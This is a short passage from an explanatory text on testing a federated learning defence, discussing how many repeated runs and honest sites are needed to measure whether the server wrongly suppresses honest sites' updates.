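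The researcher also needs many separate runs, because a site that the server drops in one round is likely to be dropped in the next. Even if the honest site kept its weight in all 45 runs, the number Rey and colleagues used, the true rate of suppression could still be as high as 6%. Repeating the test with two, three and five honest sites whose data include the attack would show how many sites it must reach before the defence accepts their updates.
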